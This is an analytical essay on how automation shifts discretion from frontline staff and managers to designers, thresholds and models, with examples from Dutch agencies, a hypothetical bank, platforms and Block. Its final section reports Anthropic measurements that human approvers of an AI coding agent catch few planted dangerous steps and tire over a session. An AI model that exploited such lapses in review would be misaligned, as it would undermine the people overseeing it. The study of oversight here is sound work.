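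Frontline officials can also keep a limited amount of discretion. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model an official who follows a default policy but can override it a limited number of times in a given period. They compared the model with records from a homelessness service, where override rates were highest on Mondays and early in the financial year. If Friday's cases were just as deserving, some people missed out on an exception because of when they applied. In such a system, the official still chooses who gets an exception, but whoever sets the number of overrides decides how much discretion the official has.

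Some of the discretion that survives automation is hard for managers to see. The sociologist Michel Crozier studied a French state-owned industrial monopoly with strict rules for nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them considerable power that appeared nowhere in the hierarchy. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to software and argues that discretion builds up wherever people remain uncertain about how an algorithm will operate. A clerk who knows that "seasonal trade" and "irregular income" lead to different credit limits can choose between them when she fills in the form, and she may have more influence over the outcome than the manager who approves it.

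### What Bovens and Zouridis found when they came back

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, but the software also determined which cases those were, for instance by flagging possible fraud, so even the officials who still had discretion could use it only on the cases they received.

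They also found that software developers seemed to have gained discretion since 2000. The traffic fines agency had put a small group of them in a separate building and left them free to come up with improvements. The group had no formal power, but it steered much of the software's development. Data analysts had also become influential, because they looked for patterns that suggested whom an agency should check or nudge. A minister or senior manager still had to approve each change, so formal authority had not moved. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's model, with the developers and analysts as the well-informed subordinates.

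Even the designers lacked full control of the older systems. The child benefit and tax software had grown over many years, and IT experts could no longer separate the decision rules from the rest of the code. Agencies also reused each other's results. For example, they used the tax office's income figures to decide means-tested benefits, so an official at one agency might be applying a choice that someone at another had made.

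Zouridis and colleagues discuss a reply to their theory by Jorna and Wagenaar, who argued in 2007 that computerisation hides frontline discretion rather than moving it. On their account, staff still interpret cases, but managers and legal advisers now learn about the work from reports instead of talking to staff. Both accounts could be true of the same agency. Designers may have taken over most of the choices, while the few left on the front line have become harder for managers to notice.

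### When nobody wrote the rule

The Dutch systems mostly applied rules that people had written. Somebody set the fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, and a driver who objected could in principle find the rule and who was responsible for it. A system that learns from data has no such rule for each outcome. Its developers give it examples and a target, and training adjusts many numbers until its outputs fit the examples.

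Suppose the bank trains its lending system on 50,000 old renewals to predict which borrowers will default. The system learns to cut an ice-cream seller's limit every January. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, describe this kind of knowledge as codifiable for machines but not for people. One copy of the system can pass it to another at almost no cost, but the head of lending can't simply read it.

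The designers still decide what the system should predict, which examples to use, what information it gets about each borrower and how high a risk should trigger a cut. A system that predicts defaults within a year will treat borrowers differently from one that predicts profit over ten years, so choosing what to predict is a policy decision. But that decision sets only the general direction. The designers did not choose what would happen to the ice-cream seller, and the result may surprise them as much as it surprises her.

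The choice of examples can also preserve former employees' habits. If the bank trains the system to copy the limits its analysts used to set, the system may keep treating some trades harshly because two or three of those analysts did. Their discretion would then still affect limits after their jobs were gone, but nobody could argue with them about it any more.

Alkhatib and Bernstein also point to a difference in timing. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photos, Facebook changed its nudity policy to allow them. Its moderators then had to decide whether the policy covered photos in which the baby wasn't feeding or the child was older. They could discuss an odd case and work out what the policy was for before ruling. An image classifier's dividing line between allowed and banned photos is set during training. The classifier applies that line even to a photo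 unlike any in its training data, and its developers can correct a mistake only afterwards, if they ever hear of it.

This contrast is weaker for today's language models, which can read a written policy and reason about an unusual case before answering. But a model that does this is filling gaps in a vague policy, much as Lipsky's officials did. Lipsky thought frontline discretion would last because public services need "human judgment that cannot be programmed" (quoted in de Boer and Raaphorst). With a learned system, nobody has to program the judgement. If the bank tells a language model to "be reasonable with seasonal businesses", the model's interpretation of "reasonable" becomes the bank's policy on thousands of loans, and that policy could change with the next version of the model.

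### Deciding what counts as an exception

Many organisations use exception routing, in which a system settles most cases and sends the rest to a person. The arrangement is much older than AI. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached the top and that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions".

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why firms give every problem first to workers who know the common ones, and have them pass on what they can't solve to specialists. It is hard to work out in advance who can solve a given problem, and this arrangement keeps experts from spending time on easy ones. Ide and Talamàs add AI to this model. In what they call a "bottom-automated" firm, AI agents do the routine work and a human expert helps when they fail. In a "top-automated" firm, people do the routine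 work and the AI is the expert. Garicano, Li and Wu suggest that AI may undermine hierarchies based on skill altogether, because a new employee who uses it can match a veteran.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, one expert can support n = 1/(h(1 − z)) workers, where z is the fraction of problems each worker solves alone and h is the fraction of the expert's time each request for help takes. If h is 0.1, the expert has time for ten requests. She can support 50 workers who solve 80 per cent of their problems. If AI agents that solve 95 per cent replace them, she can support 200 agents. Ten requests fully occupy her in both cases, but the share of problems she sees falls from one in five to one in twenty. A manager's heavy workload is therefore weak evidence of how much of the organisation's work she controls.

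How much she helps depends on which problems she gets. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models people and AI as having different strengths, so a problem the AI can't solve may be easy for a person. In this model, sending a person the AI's failures is worthwhile only if she is more likely to solve them than a problem picked at random. At the bank, this might be true of cases that a phone call could clear up, but not of those where the borrower's records are too disorganized to sort out.

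In these models, a worker who fails to solve a problem knows it. A real system has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, often with a confidence score, and somebody has to choose the score below which a case goes to a person. Alkhatib and Bernstein warn that a system can be very confident and wrong about a case unlike anything in its training data, so the most unusual cases might never reach a person.

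The choice of threshold can transfer a lot of authority. Suppose the bank's system scores 1,000 renewals, with 20 below 0.70, 80 between 0.70 and 0.90, and the rest higher. The bank's policy is that staff review every renewal about which the system is uncertain, which at first means any score below 0.90. When the reviewers fall behind, an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.70. Suppose reviewers would change the system's decision in 10 of the 20 cases they still see and in 20 of the 80 they no longer see.

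| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a person | 100 | 20 |
| Cases the system settles alone | 900 | 980 |
| Decisions that reviewers change | 30 | 10 |
| Override rate among reviewed cases | 30% | 50% |
| Share of all decisions that reviewers change | 3% | 1% |

The written policy, job titles and approval step are the same in both columns, but the system now settles 80 more cases alone, and 20 borrowers get a different result. The override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change or reject, rises from 30 to 50 per cent. A director who looked only at that rate might conclude that human oversight had grown stronger, even though reviewers were changing a third as many decisions as before.

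Even if nobody changes the 0.90 threshold, fewer files will fall below it if the vendor supplies a new version of the model that scores the same files higher. The bank's engineers could then truthfully report that they had changed no settings.

The threshold also affects what senior people know. At the bank, reviewers pass their hardest cases to the team leaders, and a few of those reach the head of lending. If most of the 80 cases were seasonal businesses, she will hear few complaints about them from her staff after the change, and may think the system has learned to handle them. Whoever decides what counts as an exception controls much of what she learns about her own department.

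The later history of Dutch student grants shows how much harm this can do, even with very simple software. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the agency that now runs the grants, used a risk profile to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The profile scored students on their type of education, age and how far they lived from their parents. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), the developers drew on their "experiences" and "common sense" to design the profile, and DUO never evaluated it. Caseworkers used the scores and some criteria of their own to choose whom to investigate, and inspectors then visited the students' homes.

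People therefore took part in every investigation, but they mostly saw students the profile had flagged. Students with a non-European migration background were disproportionately likely to get a high risk score. The caseworkers didn't correct this, and their own selection probably made it worse. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that 97 per cent of the students in the resulting court cases had a migration background. About 10,000 students had to pay fines or return money, and inspectors visited another 12,000 without financial consequences. In 2026, the government accepted liability and set aside 80 million euros.

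Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, which the government agency DUO published, describes the profile as simple and effective. The profile may well have found some fraud. But for eleven years, without any machine learning, a handful of developers' hunches had shaped whom the agency suspected.

### Placing each decision

For each task in the inventory that used to involve discretion, an investigator can ask six questions.

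1. Who last changed how these cases turn out? The answer should be in the change logs for rules, thresholds, instructions and model versions. Ask the executive who approved the change which cases she expected it to affect. If she was roughly right, the decision was hers. If she can't say, it probably belonged to whoever proposed the change.
2. Can anyone find the rule that settled a particular case? If so, find out who wrote it and whether the law or policy allowed another reading. If there is no rule, alter ten old files slightly and ask the designers to predict the results. The worse their predictions, the more of the decision lies with the machine.
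3. Who chose the system's target and training examples, and can the organisation change them? A vendor may have made these choices. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) notes that restrictive procurement contracts can make it hard for staff even to get information about a model.
4. Who sets the line between routine cases and exceptions, and when did it last move? Count the cases that crossed it, including any that crossed because of a new version of the model.
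5. What can frontline staff still change? Watch them enter a few cases, and ask what they do when they think the system is about to get one wrong.
6. Who could make an exception for one person this afternoon? If nobody could, the discretion to be lenient has gone, even if people still write all the rules.

The answers may differ between tasks that one analyst used to do in a single morning. The invented findings below show how they might differ at the bank.

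| Choice | What the investigator finds | Who makes it now |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept overall | The head of lending sets a target each year and correctly predicts its effects | An executive |
| Which files need a closer look | The vendor's engineer lowered the threshold to clear a backlog | A designer |
| What limit a seasonal bakery gets | The designers' predictions for the ten altered files were no better than guesses | The machine |
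| Whether to believe a borrower's explanation | Nobody phones borrowers any more | Nobody |

This bank's phone calls with borrowers ended because the new system had no field for what borrowers said, and no executive had decided that the bank should stop listening to them.

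## Examining what managers still decide

The bank's two team leaders kept their jobs when the analysts left. They still settle hard cases, but only the ones the system sends them. Much of their work used to be managing the analysts, which meant handing out files, monitoring the pace and noticing who was careless. Software can take over that kind of work without changing a manager's title. It can also eliminate the manager's job and leave her staff in place, which is roughly what one of the earliest forecasts about office computers predicted.

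In 1958, large American companies were decentralising and hiring many middle managers. Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in *Management in the 1980s* that computers would reverse both trends within thirty years. They expected set rules to govern much of the middle manager's work, top managers to take back decisions, and the ranks in between to shrink. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, compare the organisation implied by such forecasts to an hourglass, with some senior managers at the top, few people in the middle, and many clerks and first-line supervisors at the bottom. Pyramid replacement differs from these forecasts in that it replaces the clerks first.

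The forecast that middle management would disappear looked wrong for a long time. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker recalls that experts announced it would be gone by 1980 just when it was beginning a twenty-year boom.

The studies that Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed in 1993 found conflicting effects of computerisation on management. Nineteen insurance companies had fewer levels of management after they computerised, and made more of their decisions at the top. A shoe manufacturer that computerised its planning cut its clerical staff by 17 per cent but increased its managerial staff by more than 22 per cent. At 53 American state employment agencies, automation freed some of the junior managers' time, so their superiors passed work down to them, and managers at each higher level did the same.

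Pinsonneault and Kraemer think the effect of computers on the number of middle managers depends on who controls the computers. Where top managers make most decisions, including those about computing, they use computers to reduce the number of middle managers. Where these decisions are spread more widely, middle managers use computers to increase their own numbers. This fits a study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers, in which computers at the plants were associated with decentralised decisions and computers at head office with centralised ones. The explanation is tentative, partly because only one of the studies that found a decrease in middle managers defined "middle management".

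Large companies did eventually flatten. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the average number of managers between a chief executive and a division head fell from 1.58 in 1986 to 1.15 in 1999. Companies usually say they remove layers to push decisions down. Julie Wulf of Harvard Business School tested this using 15 years of data on 300 large US firms, along with interviews and chief executives' calendars (Roberto, 2012, *Does a Flat Organization Have Negative Consequences?*). According to UMBC's *What Really Happens When You Have Fewer Managers*, she found that flattened firms had "more control and decision-making at the top". Leavitt and Whisler were right about where the decisions would go, at least in these firms, but may have been wrong about the cause, since Wulf's work with Maria Guadalupe attributes the flattening more to competition than to computers.

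### Tools that inform and tools that connect

The record may be so mixed because computers do two things for an organisation. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) separates tools that make information easier to get from tools that make it easier to consult someone. In its examples, nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they can easily look up the knowledge. Ambassadors once made decisions about war and peace because asking their government took too long, but now they mostly take instructions.

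The theory builds on Garicano's model, in which workers handle common problems and ask a manager about the rest. Suppose a problem comes up ten times a year. Training a worker to solve it costs $400 a year, and each question takes up $50 of a manager's time. Asking would cost $500 a year, so the firm trains the worker. If a messaging system then cuts the cost of a question to $25, asking costs $250, and the decision moves up to the manager. If a good database also cuts the cost of training to $200, the decision moves back down to the worker.

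More generally, let f(z) be how often problem z comes up, with problems ranked from the most common to the rarest. Let a be the cost of teaching a worker every problem, h the share of a manager's time that a question takes, and m the cost of that manager. The last problem worth teaching is the one where hmf(z) = a. When h falls, workers learn fewer problems and ask managers about the rarer ones. When a falls, workers learn to handle rarer problems themselves.

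Bloom and colleagues studied technology and autonomy at manufacturers in the United States and Europe. Plant managers with enterprise resource planning software, which combines a company's data on orders, stocks, production and finance, had more autonomy from head office over investment, hiring, new products and marketing. Production workers with computer-aided design and manufacturing tools had more say over their tasks and pace. Intranets, which make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy for both groups.

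Firms choose their own software, so firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been more likely to buy planning software. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used two influences on the choice that had little to do with trust. One was a firm's distance from the headquarters of SAP, the leading vendor, in Walldorf, Germany, because planning software spread outwards from there. The other was national telecoms regulation, which affected the price of running an intranet. Both strengthened the original results.

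An AI system can be either kind of tool. A team leader at the bank might use one to find every seasonal business whose limit fell last winter, and then decide what to do about them. She gets information more easily and has more room to decide. She might instead ask the system what to do and then do it. She then learns nothing, and in the model's terms she has consulted a superior who answers instantly and takes almost no effort to ask. With h near zero, workers ask about nearly everything. Bloom and colleagues measured how decisions moved between people, so their results don't settle which use is more common.

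### What the OECD survey counted

Algorithmic management is software that wholly or partly does managers' work of instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, produced the first figures on its use that can be compared across several countries. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the OECD's survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Mid-level managers said which of 15 uses of such software their firms had adopted.

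The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90 per cent of firms in the United States had at least one of the 15, compared with an average of 79 per cent across the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

| Type of tool | Uses in the survey | Europe (four countries) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Allocate schedules, allocate activities, assign clients, give task instructions | 69% | 25% |
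| Monitoring | Track completed work, hours, speed, conversations, location, fatigue, health and safety | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | Set targets, reward good work, sanction poor work, keep a leaderboard | 35% | 11% |

The headline figures are high because the definition is broad, as the OECD acknowledges. A firm needs only one of the 15 uses to count as an adopter. The software need not involve AI, and it counts even if it collects data about workers without processing the data. An office could qualify by having an electronic time clock, which makes no decisions. The figures for particular uses are more informative about authority. Across all six countries, 23 per cent of firms had tools for rewarding good work, and only 14 per cent had tools for sanctioning poor work.

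The American answers are also oddly uniform. Adoption averaged about 90 per cent for each type of tool, more than three quarters of managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses, and very few reported under eight. American firms may buy these tools in bundles, but some managers may also have ticked nearly everything on the list regardless of what their firms used.

A survey of workers can give a very different picture of the same firm. If a company of 1,000 people uses scheduling software for 30 of them, an employer survey counts the whole company as an adopter, but a survey of its employees would find that the software affects 3 per cent of them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveys employees, and the OECD points to its work as a complement. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, surveys managers about their workplace in its European Company Survey and workers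 about their own jobs in its European Working Conditions Survey. The two types of figure can differ and both be right, though workers may undercount because they don't always know that software drew up their shifts.

### Better decisions, unclear responsibility

Among managers who use these tools, 60 per cent think their own decisions have improved. They attribute this to more information, speed and autonomy. Yet 28 per cent say it is unclear who is accountable when a decision turns out wrong, and 27 per cent say they cannot follow the tools' logic.

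These could be different people, since 60 and 28 add up to less than 100. But nearly two thirds of the users have at least one concern about the tools when concerns about bias and workers' health are also counted. So at least about a quarter of users must have a concern and still think their decisions have improved.

One way to reconcile the two views is that a manager may have gained autonomy from her boss and lost it to the software. If the bank's team leaders no longer have to ask the head of lending about awkward files, they will feel freer and report more autonomy in a survey, even if they accept whatever limit the system proposes. The plant managers whom Bloom and colleagues studied gained autonomy in the same sense, relative to head office.

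Better results don't show that managers still have control either, because a superior in Aghion and Tirole's model can get better results while making fewer of the choices herself. A manager who has no doubt about accountability may just know that she will be blamed for choices she didn't make, as the head of lending will be.

Managers can answer some of the survey's questions, such as whether the firm has scheduling software, whether they wait less for approval and whether the tool confuses them. They are much less able to tell what they would have decided without the tool, especially if they saw its recommendation before forming a view. Their answers also reflect general attitudes. American managers commonly believe that these tools reduce bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan are more likely to see no effect or more bias. The survey also reached only people who were still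 managers, so it missed anyone whose job the software had replaced.

The most useful result for judging control is probably that 27 per cent of managers can't follow the logic. Such a manager can still reject a recommendation, but she would struggle to say what would have changed it or to recognise when to reject it. The figure doesn't measure how often managers try to do this. Nearly 90 per cent of managers report that their firm has at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers, but the OECD notes that more research is needed on whether these work.

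### Drivers without dispatchers

All 15 uses on the OECD's list are tasks supervisors used to do, and most of the workers they supervised are still there. Ride-hailing and food delivery companies went furthest in automating supervision. At a traditional taxi firm, a dispatcher assigns passengers to drivers, and a manager sets shifts and handles complaints. On a platform like Uber, software calculates the fare and offers each trip to a driver, who has a few seconds to accept it. Passengers rate the driver. If his average falls too low, or the software detects what looks like fraud, the company may close his account, which amounts to dismissing him. Delivery apps manage couriers similarly.

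These companies automated dispatch, pay and much of discipline while people still did the driving and cycling, because software could match drivers to passengers long before it could drive a car through a city. That contradicts a strict bottom-up order. Drago could reply that pyramid replacement covers office work at large firms, and that few platforms dismissed a layer of dispatchers, since they started without one. Both points are fair, but the second also means that an investigator who looked for automation in a platform's staff records would find hardly any, even though software does most of the managing.

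A dispatcher could keep a nervous new driver off the Saturday night shift, or overlook a missed booking because the driver's child was ill. On a platform, some of that discretion has passed to the people who set the matching software's goals, such as short waits or keeping the drivers on the road busy. Other decisions that were once hers are now determined by the software's learned predictions about demand and fraud. A driver can still be forgiven only if staff can review his case and reopen his account, and Dutch courts have considered whether staff at such companies really do this.

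Drivers still decide when to log on, and they can turn trips down, although they may not know how that affects later offers. They also know that an app manages them. Dispatch decisions don't carry a signature that would suggest a person made them.

### Block's plan to do without middle managers

Companies had been cutting middle management for years before AI agents arrived, as Munis (2026) notes in *Fortune*. In September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told its divisions to raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15 per cent within about six months, mainly to reduce bureaucracy. Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, has gone further and given AI as the reason.

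On 26 February 2026, Jack Dorsey, the head of Block, announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. About five weeks later, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, by Dorsey and Roelof Botha, described what would replace the old structure. Botha is a partner at the investment firm Sequoia and sits on Block's board, according to Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, so both writers benefit if investors like the plan.

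Dorsey and Botha argue that one leader can manage three to eight people, so an organisation of thousands needs layers of managers to carry information up and down, and each layer slows that information. Block's staff work remotely and leave records of nearly everything, including code, plans and discussions. Dorsey and Botha want AI to build a "world model" of the company from these records, so that anyone can find out what is being built and what is stuck without asking a manager. A second model would describe each customer, based on the payments Block handles for both buyers and sellers.

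An "intelligence layer" would sit on top of these and combine Block's services into offers. Dorsey and Botha give the example of a restaurant heading into a seasonal dip that the model recognizes from past data. The layer puts together a short-term loan, adjusts the repayments and offers it before the owner thinks of borrowing. They stress that no product manager decided to build this offer.

| Who or what | Its part in decisions under the plan |
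|---|---|
| Individual contributors | Decide how to build and run their own part of the system, using the world model for context |
| Directly responsible individuals | Own a problem that crosses teams, such as merchants leaving, perhaps for 90 days, and can draw on other teams' resources |
| Player-coaches | Develop the people around them while still doing technical work |
| Intelligence layer | Works out which services to combine for which customer, and when to offer them |

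People would also make the calls that the model "shouldn't make on its own", especially ethical decisions, novel situations and moments when a mistake could destroy the company. For this exception routing to work, somebody or something has to recognise that a situation is novel or raises an ethical question. The restaurant's loan would probably be routine for Block, even though the restaurant's survival could depend on it. Dorsey and Botha don't explain who would decide which calls go to people or who would set the intelligence layer's targets.

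The plan also changes how Block decides what to build. When the layer can't assemble an offer because Block lacks some service, that failure goes onto the list of future projects. Directly responsible individuals would still set priorities, but they would choose largely from a list that the system's failures had produced. Park's argument about systems that propose the options applies here too.

It is hard to predict whether the plan would centralise control. Bloom and colleagues' results suggest that engineers would decide more for themselves if they could use the world model to learn things that only managers used to know. But Dorsey could consult the same model, and Wulf's flattened firms ended up with more control at the top. According to research described by Knowledge at Wharton, executives also have a motive to automate the more uncertain parts of a business, because doing so makes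 them less dependent on what middle managers know. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Block's executives would be replacing one well-informed subordinate, the middle manager, with another that has even more information, the world model.

The weakest part of the argument is its picture of what managers do. Dorsey and Botha treat the traditional manager mainly as someone who passes information along. Many of the researchers in Pinsonneault and Kraemer's review thought computers would replace only that part of the job, and that managers would spend the time they saved on interpreting information, dealing with people and making decisions. A manager who tells executives that a launch date is impossible is passing on information, but she is also taking a position she may have to defend. A world model could show that the project is late, but somebody would still have to argue for moving the date.

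### What has happened at Block since

Dorsey and Botha said the reorganisation was at an early stage and expected parts of it to break. Reports since then cover tools, speed and job cuts, but contain little about who makes which decisions.

In July 2026, Block released Buzz, an open-source workspace that AI agents join as members alongside employees. Buzz logs every action an agent takes under the agent's own identity (PYMNTS, *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees*, 2026). An auditor could use the log to find out which agent sent an offer or changed a setting, but would need other evidence to learn who gave the agent its goal and whether the employee who approved its work seriously considered alternatives.

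In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and shipping products faster despite having cut nearly half its staff, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Releases may be faster because fewer people have to agree to them, or equally because programmers have better tools, in which case the same people may still be making the decisions.

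Block's finance and operating chief, Amrita Ahuja, told a conference in October that she expected companies' organisation charts to include AI agents, and that she had heard of a couple that already did. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, reports that Ahuja thinks employees will train and deploy these agents, which need to understand their goals, and that the goals may change. If ordinary employees set those goals, they would take over some of the authority that middle managers used to have. Putting agents on the chart would also make the automation easier to see, because the chart would no longer suggest that people do all the work.

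Block cut more jobs in November. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, lists the affected departments as customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. Block's notice to staff mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and moving people onto more complex work, but it did not mention AI. The number of jobs cut is unknown. Risk staff at a payments company typically decide whether a strange-looking payment is fraud or just an unusual purchase, so these cuts may have removed more frontline discretion than the word "routine" suggests.

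Block thus announced the end of middle management months before it made these cuts to its operations staff. That order fits poorly with the bottom-up account, but it isn't a clean counterexample, because February's 4,000 job cuts may have included many frontline jobs.

AI may also explain less of the shrinkage than Dorsey suggests. Block had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that the company had grown much faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, so February's cuts may partly have completed a correction that began before the AI plan. Gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, but that figure doesn't show whether Dorsey, the remaining engineers or the intelligence layer made the decisions behind it. To find out, somebody would have to check which employee, if any, could have stopped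 a few of the loans that Block offered to restaurants.

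## Testing whether human approval changes the outcome

An employee at Block may be able to stop loans to restaurants but never do so. That could be because the loans are all sound or because nobody is checking them, and the approval records would look the same either way. To tell which, an investigator has to find out whether the approver could make a real decision and what she did when the machine was wrong.

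### What an approval needs

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats approval as substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. In an ordinary office, an approver needs information, time, competence, alternatives and the power to refuse. Someone who lacks any one of these may be unable to change the outcome.

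The head of lending has five hours a week for 400 renewals, or 45 seconds each. Her analysts used to spend about an hour on each. In 45 seconds she can read the borrower's name, the old limit and the new one. She could open the accounts, but only by skipping other files. Even then, she wouldn't know what the borrower would have said on the phone.

She is competent to judge the accounts because she started out as an analyst, but her successor may never have read a set of accounts for a living. The screen lets her approve or reject a limit, but if she rejects it, no analyst is left to work out a better one, so the file may simply go back to the system that proposed it. She also has an incentive to approve if a rejection requires a written justification while an approval takes one click, or if her bonus depends on how fast renewals go out.

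An investigator can largely test whether a reviewer's approval changes the outcome by sitting next to her on a Friday, asking her to reject a file, and watching what happens to it.

Organisations often try to improve such approvals by adding an explanation or a confidence score to each recommendation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that this hasn't reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. That isn't very surprising, since approvers get no extra time to read the explanations.

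### Why people approve wrong recommendations

Even people who have everything they need to catch errors often let them through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence that might contradict it. People may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. They told students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent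 of the time.

Doctors make similar mistakes with today's chatbots, even after training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases and ChatGPT's recommendations to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. The gap would presumably have been much larger if the doctors shown the errors had copied every wrong recommendation, so they must have resisted some.

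*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job applicants with or without help from a simulated AI. People who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose applicants of different races equally often. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured that race's applicants up to 90 per cent of the time.

Few experiments have tested executives. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, others consulted ChatGPT, and all could revise their forecasts. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and its revised forecasts were less accurate than the other group's. One company's share price is a noisy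 test of judgement, and the design can't separate the harm done by ChatGPT from the benefit of talking to sceptical colleagues. But the result suggests that seniority doesn't protect executives from making worse judgements when they consult a chatbot instead of colleagues, which is much the same change they make when they replace a meeting with a chatbot.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, draws a harsher conclusion from research like this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty systems look safe, which helps agencies justify adopting them. When something goes wrong, the agency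 and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

A weak reviewer seems better than none if the agency would have adopted the system anyway, since a citizen at least has somebody to complain to. That argument fails if the promise of human review is what persuaded people to accept the system, as it often is with decisions about benefits or policing. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it is appropriate and that there is evidence people can oversee it in the way proposed, and then submit that case to public review. The bank could apply the same standard by measuring how many errors its head of lending catches before it relies on her to catch them.

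### What reviewers stopped

Anthropic made this kind of measurement in software development. Its programming tool, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each step before taking it. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company had 1,053 paid testers use the tool and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped 143 of these, so their catch rate (the share of wrong machine recommendations that a human reviewer notices and stops) was 13.6 per cent. It was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after a tester had answered 50 or more requests.

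Anthropic had an interest in a low catch rate, because it was announcing that the tool would stop asking most users to approve each step. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like fatigue or habit, but some of it may come from differences between testers, since people who approve requests without reading them will reach the fiftieth sooner. I would be surprised if reviewers in another field had exactly this catch rate, and an organisation that wants to know its own has to plant a few errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

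In real use, people reject only 3 per cent of the tool's requests to take a single step. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most steps are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the tool presents for approval. Users see a plan before the work starts, when changing course is easy, and it describes something they have an opinion about, whereas a request for one step arrives in the middle of the job, often as one of dozens. At some point, 62 per cent of users have told the tool to stop asking about certain steps or about all of them.

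Some of the 39 per cent will be people who changed their minds or wanted a small revision, so the figure isn't a catch rate. Still, it suggests that the bank might get more from its head of lending by asking her once a month how to treat seasonal businesses than by asking her 400 times a week whether to approve a limit. She would then need a way to check that the system followed her answer.

### Why the override rate isn't enough

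Most organisations already know their override rate, but few know their catch rate, which can be very different. Suppose two reviewers at the bank each handle 1,000 renewals, 40 of which are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, actually wrong | 28 | 3 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 7.5% |
| Wrong renewals that go through | 12 | 37 |

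Rejecting 30 files at random would stop one wrong renewal on average, so reviewer B is only slightly better than chance. Both reviewers change the outcome equally often, so they would look the same in a report that listed only overrides.

An override rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may not be checking the recommendations or the system may have made no mistakes that month. The bank can tell which only if it knows how many recommendations were wrong, either because it planted errors or because someone reworked a sample of files without seeing the system's answers.

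### Do experienced users supervise better?

People who use AI agents a lot tend to stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the tool starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

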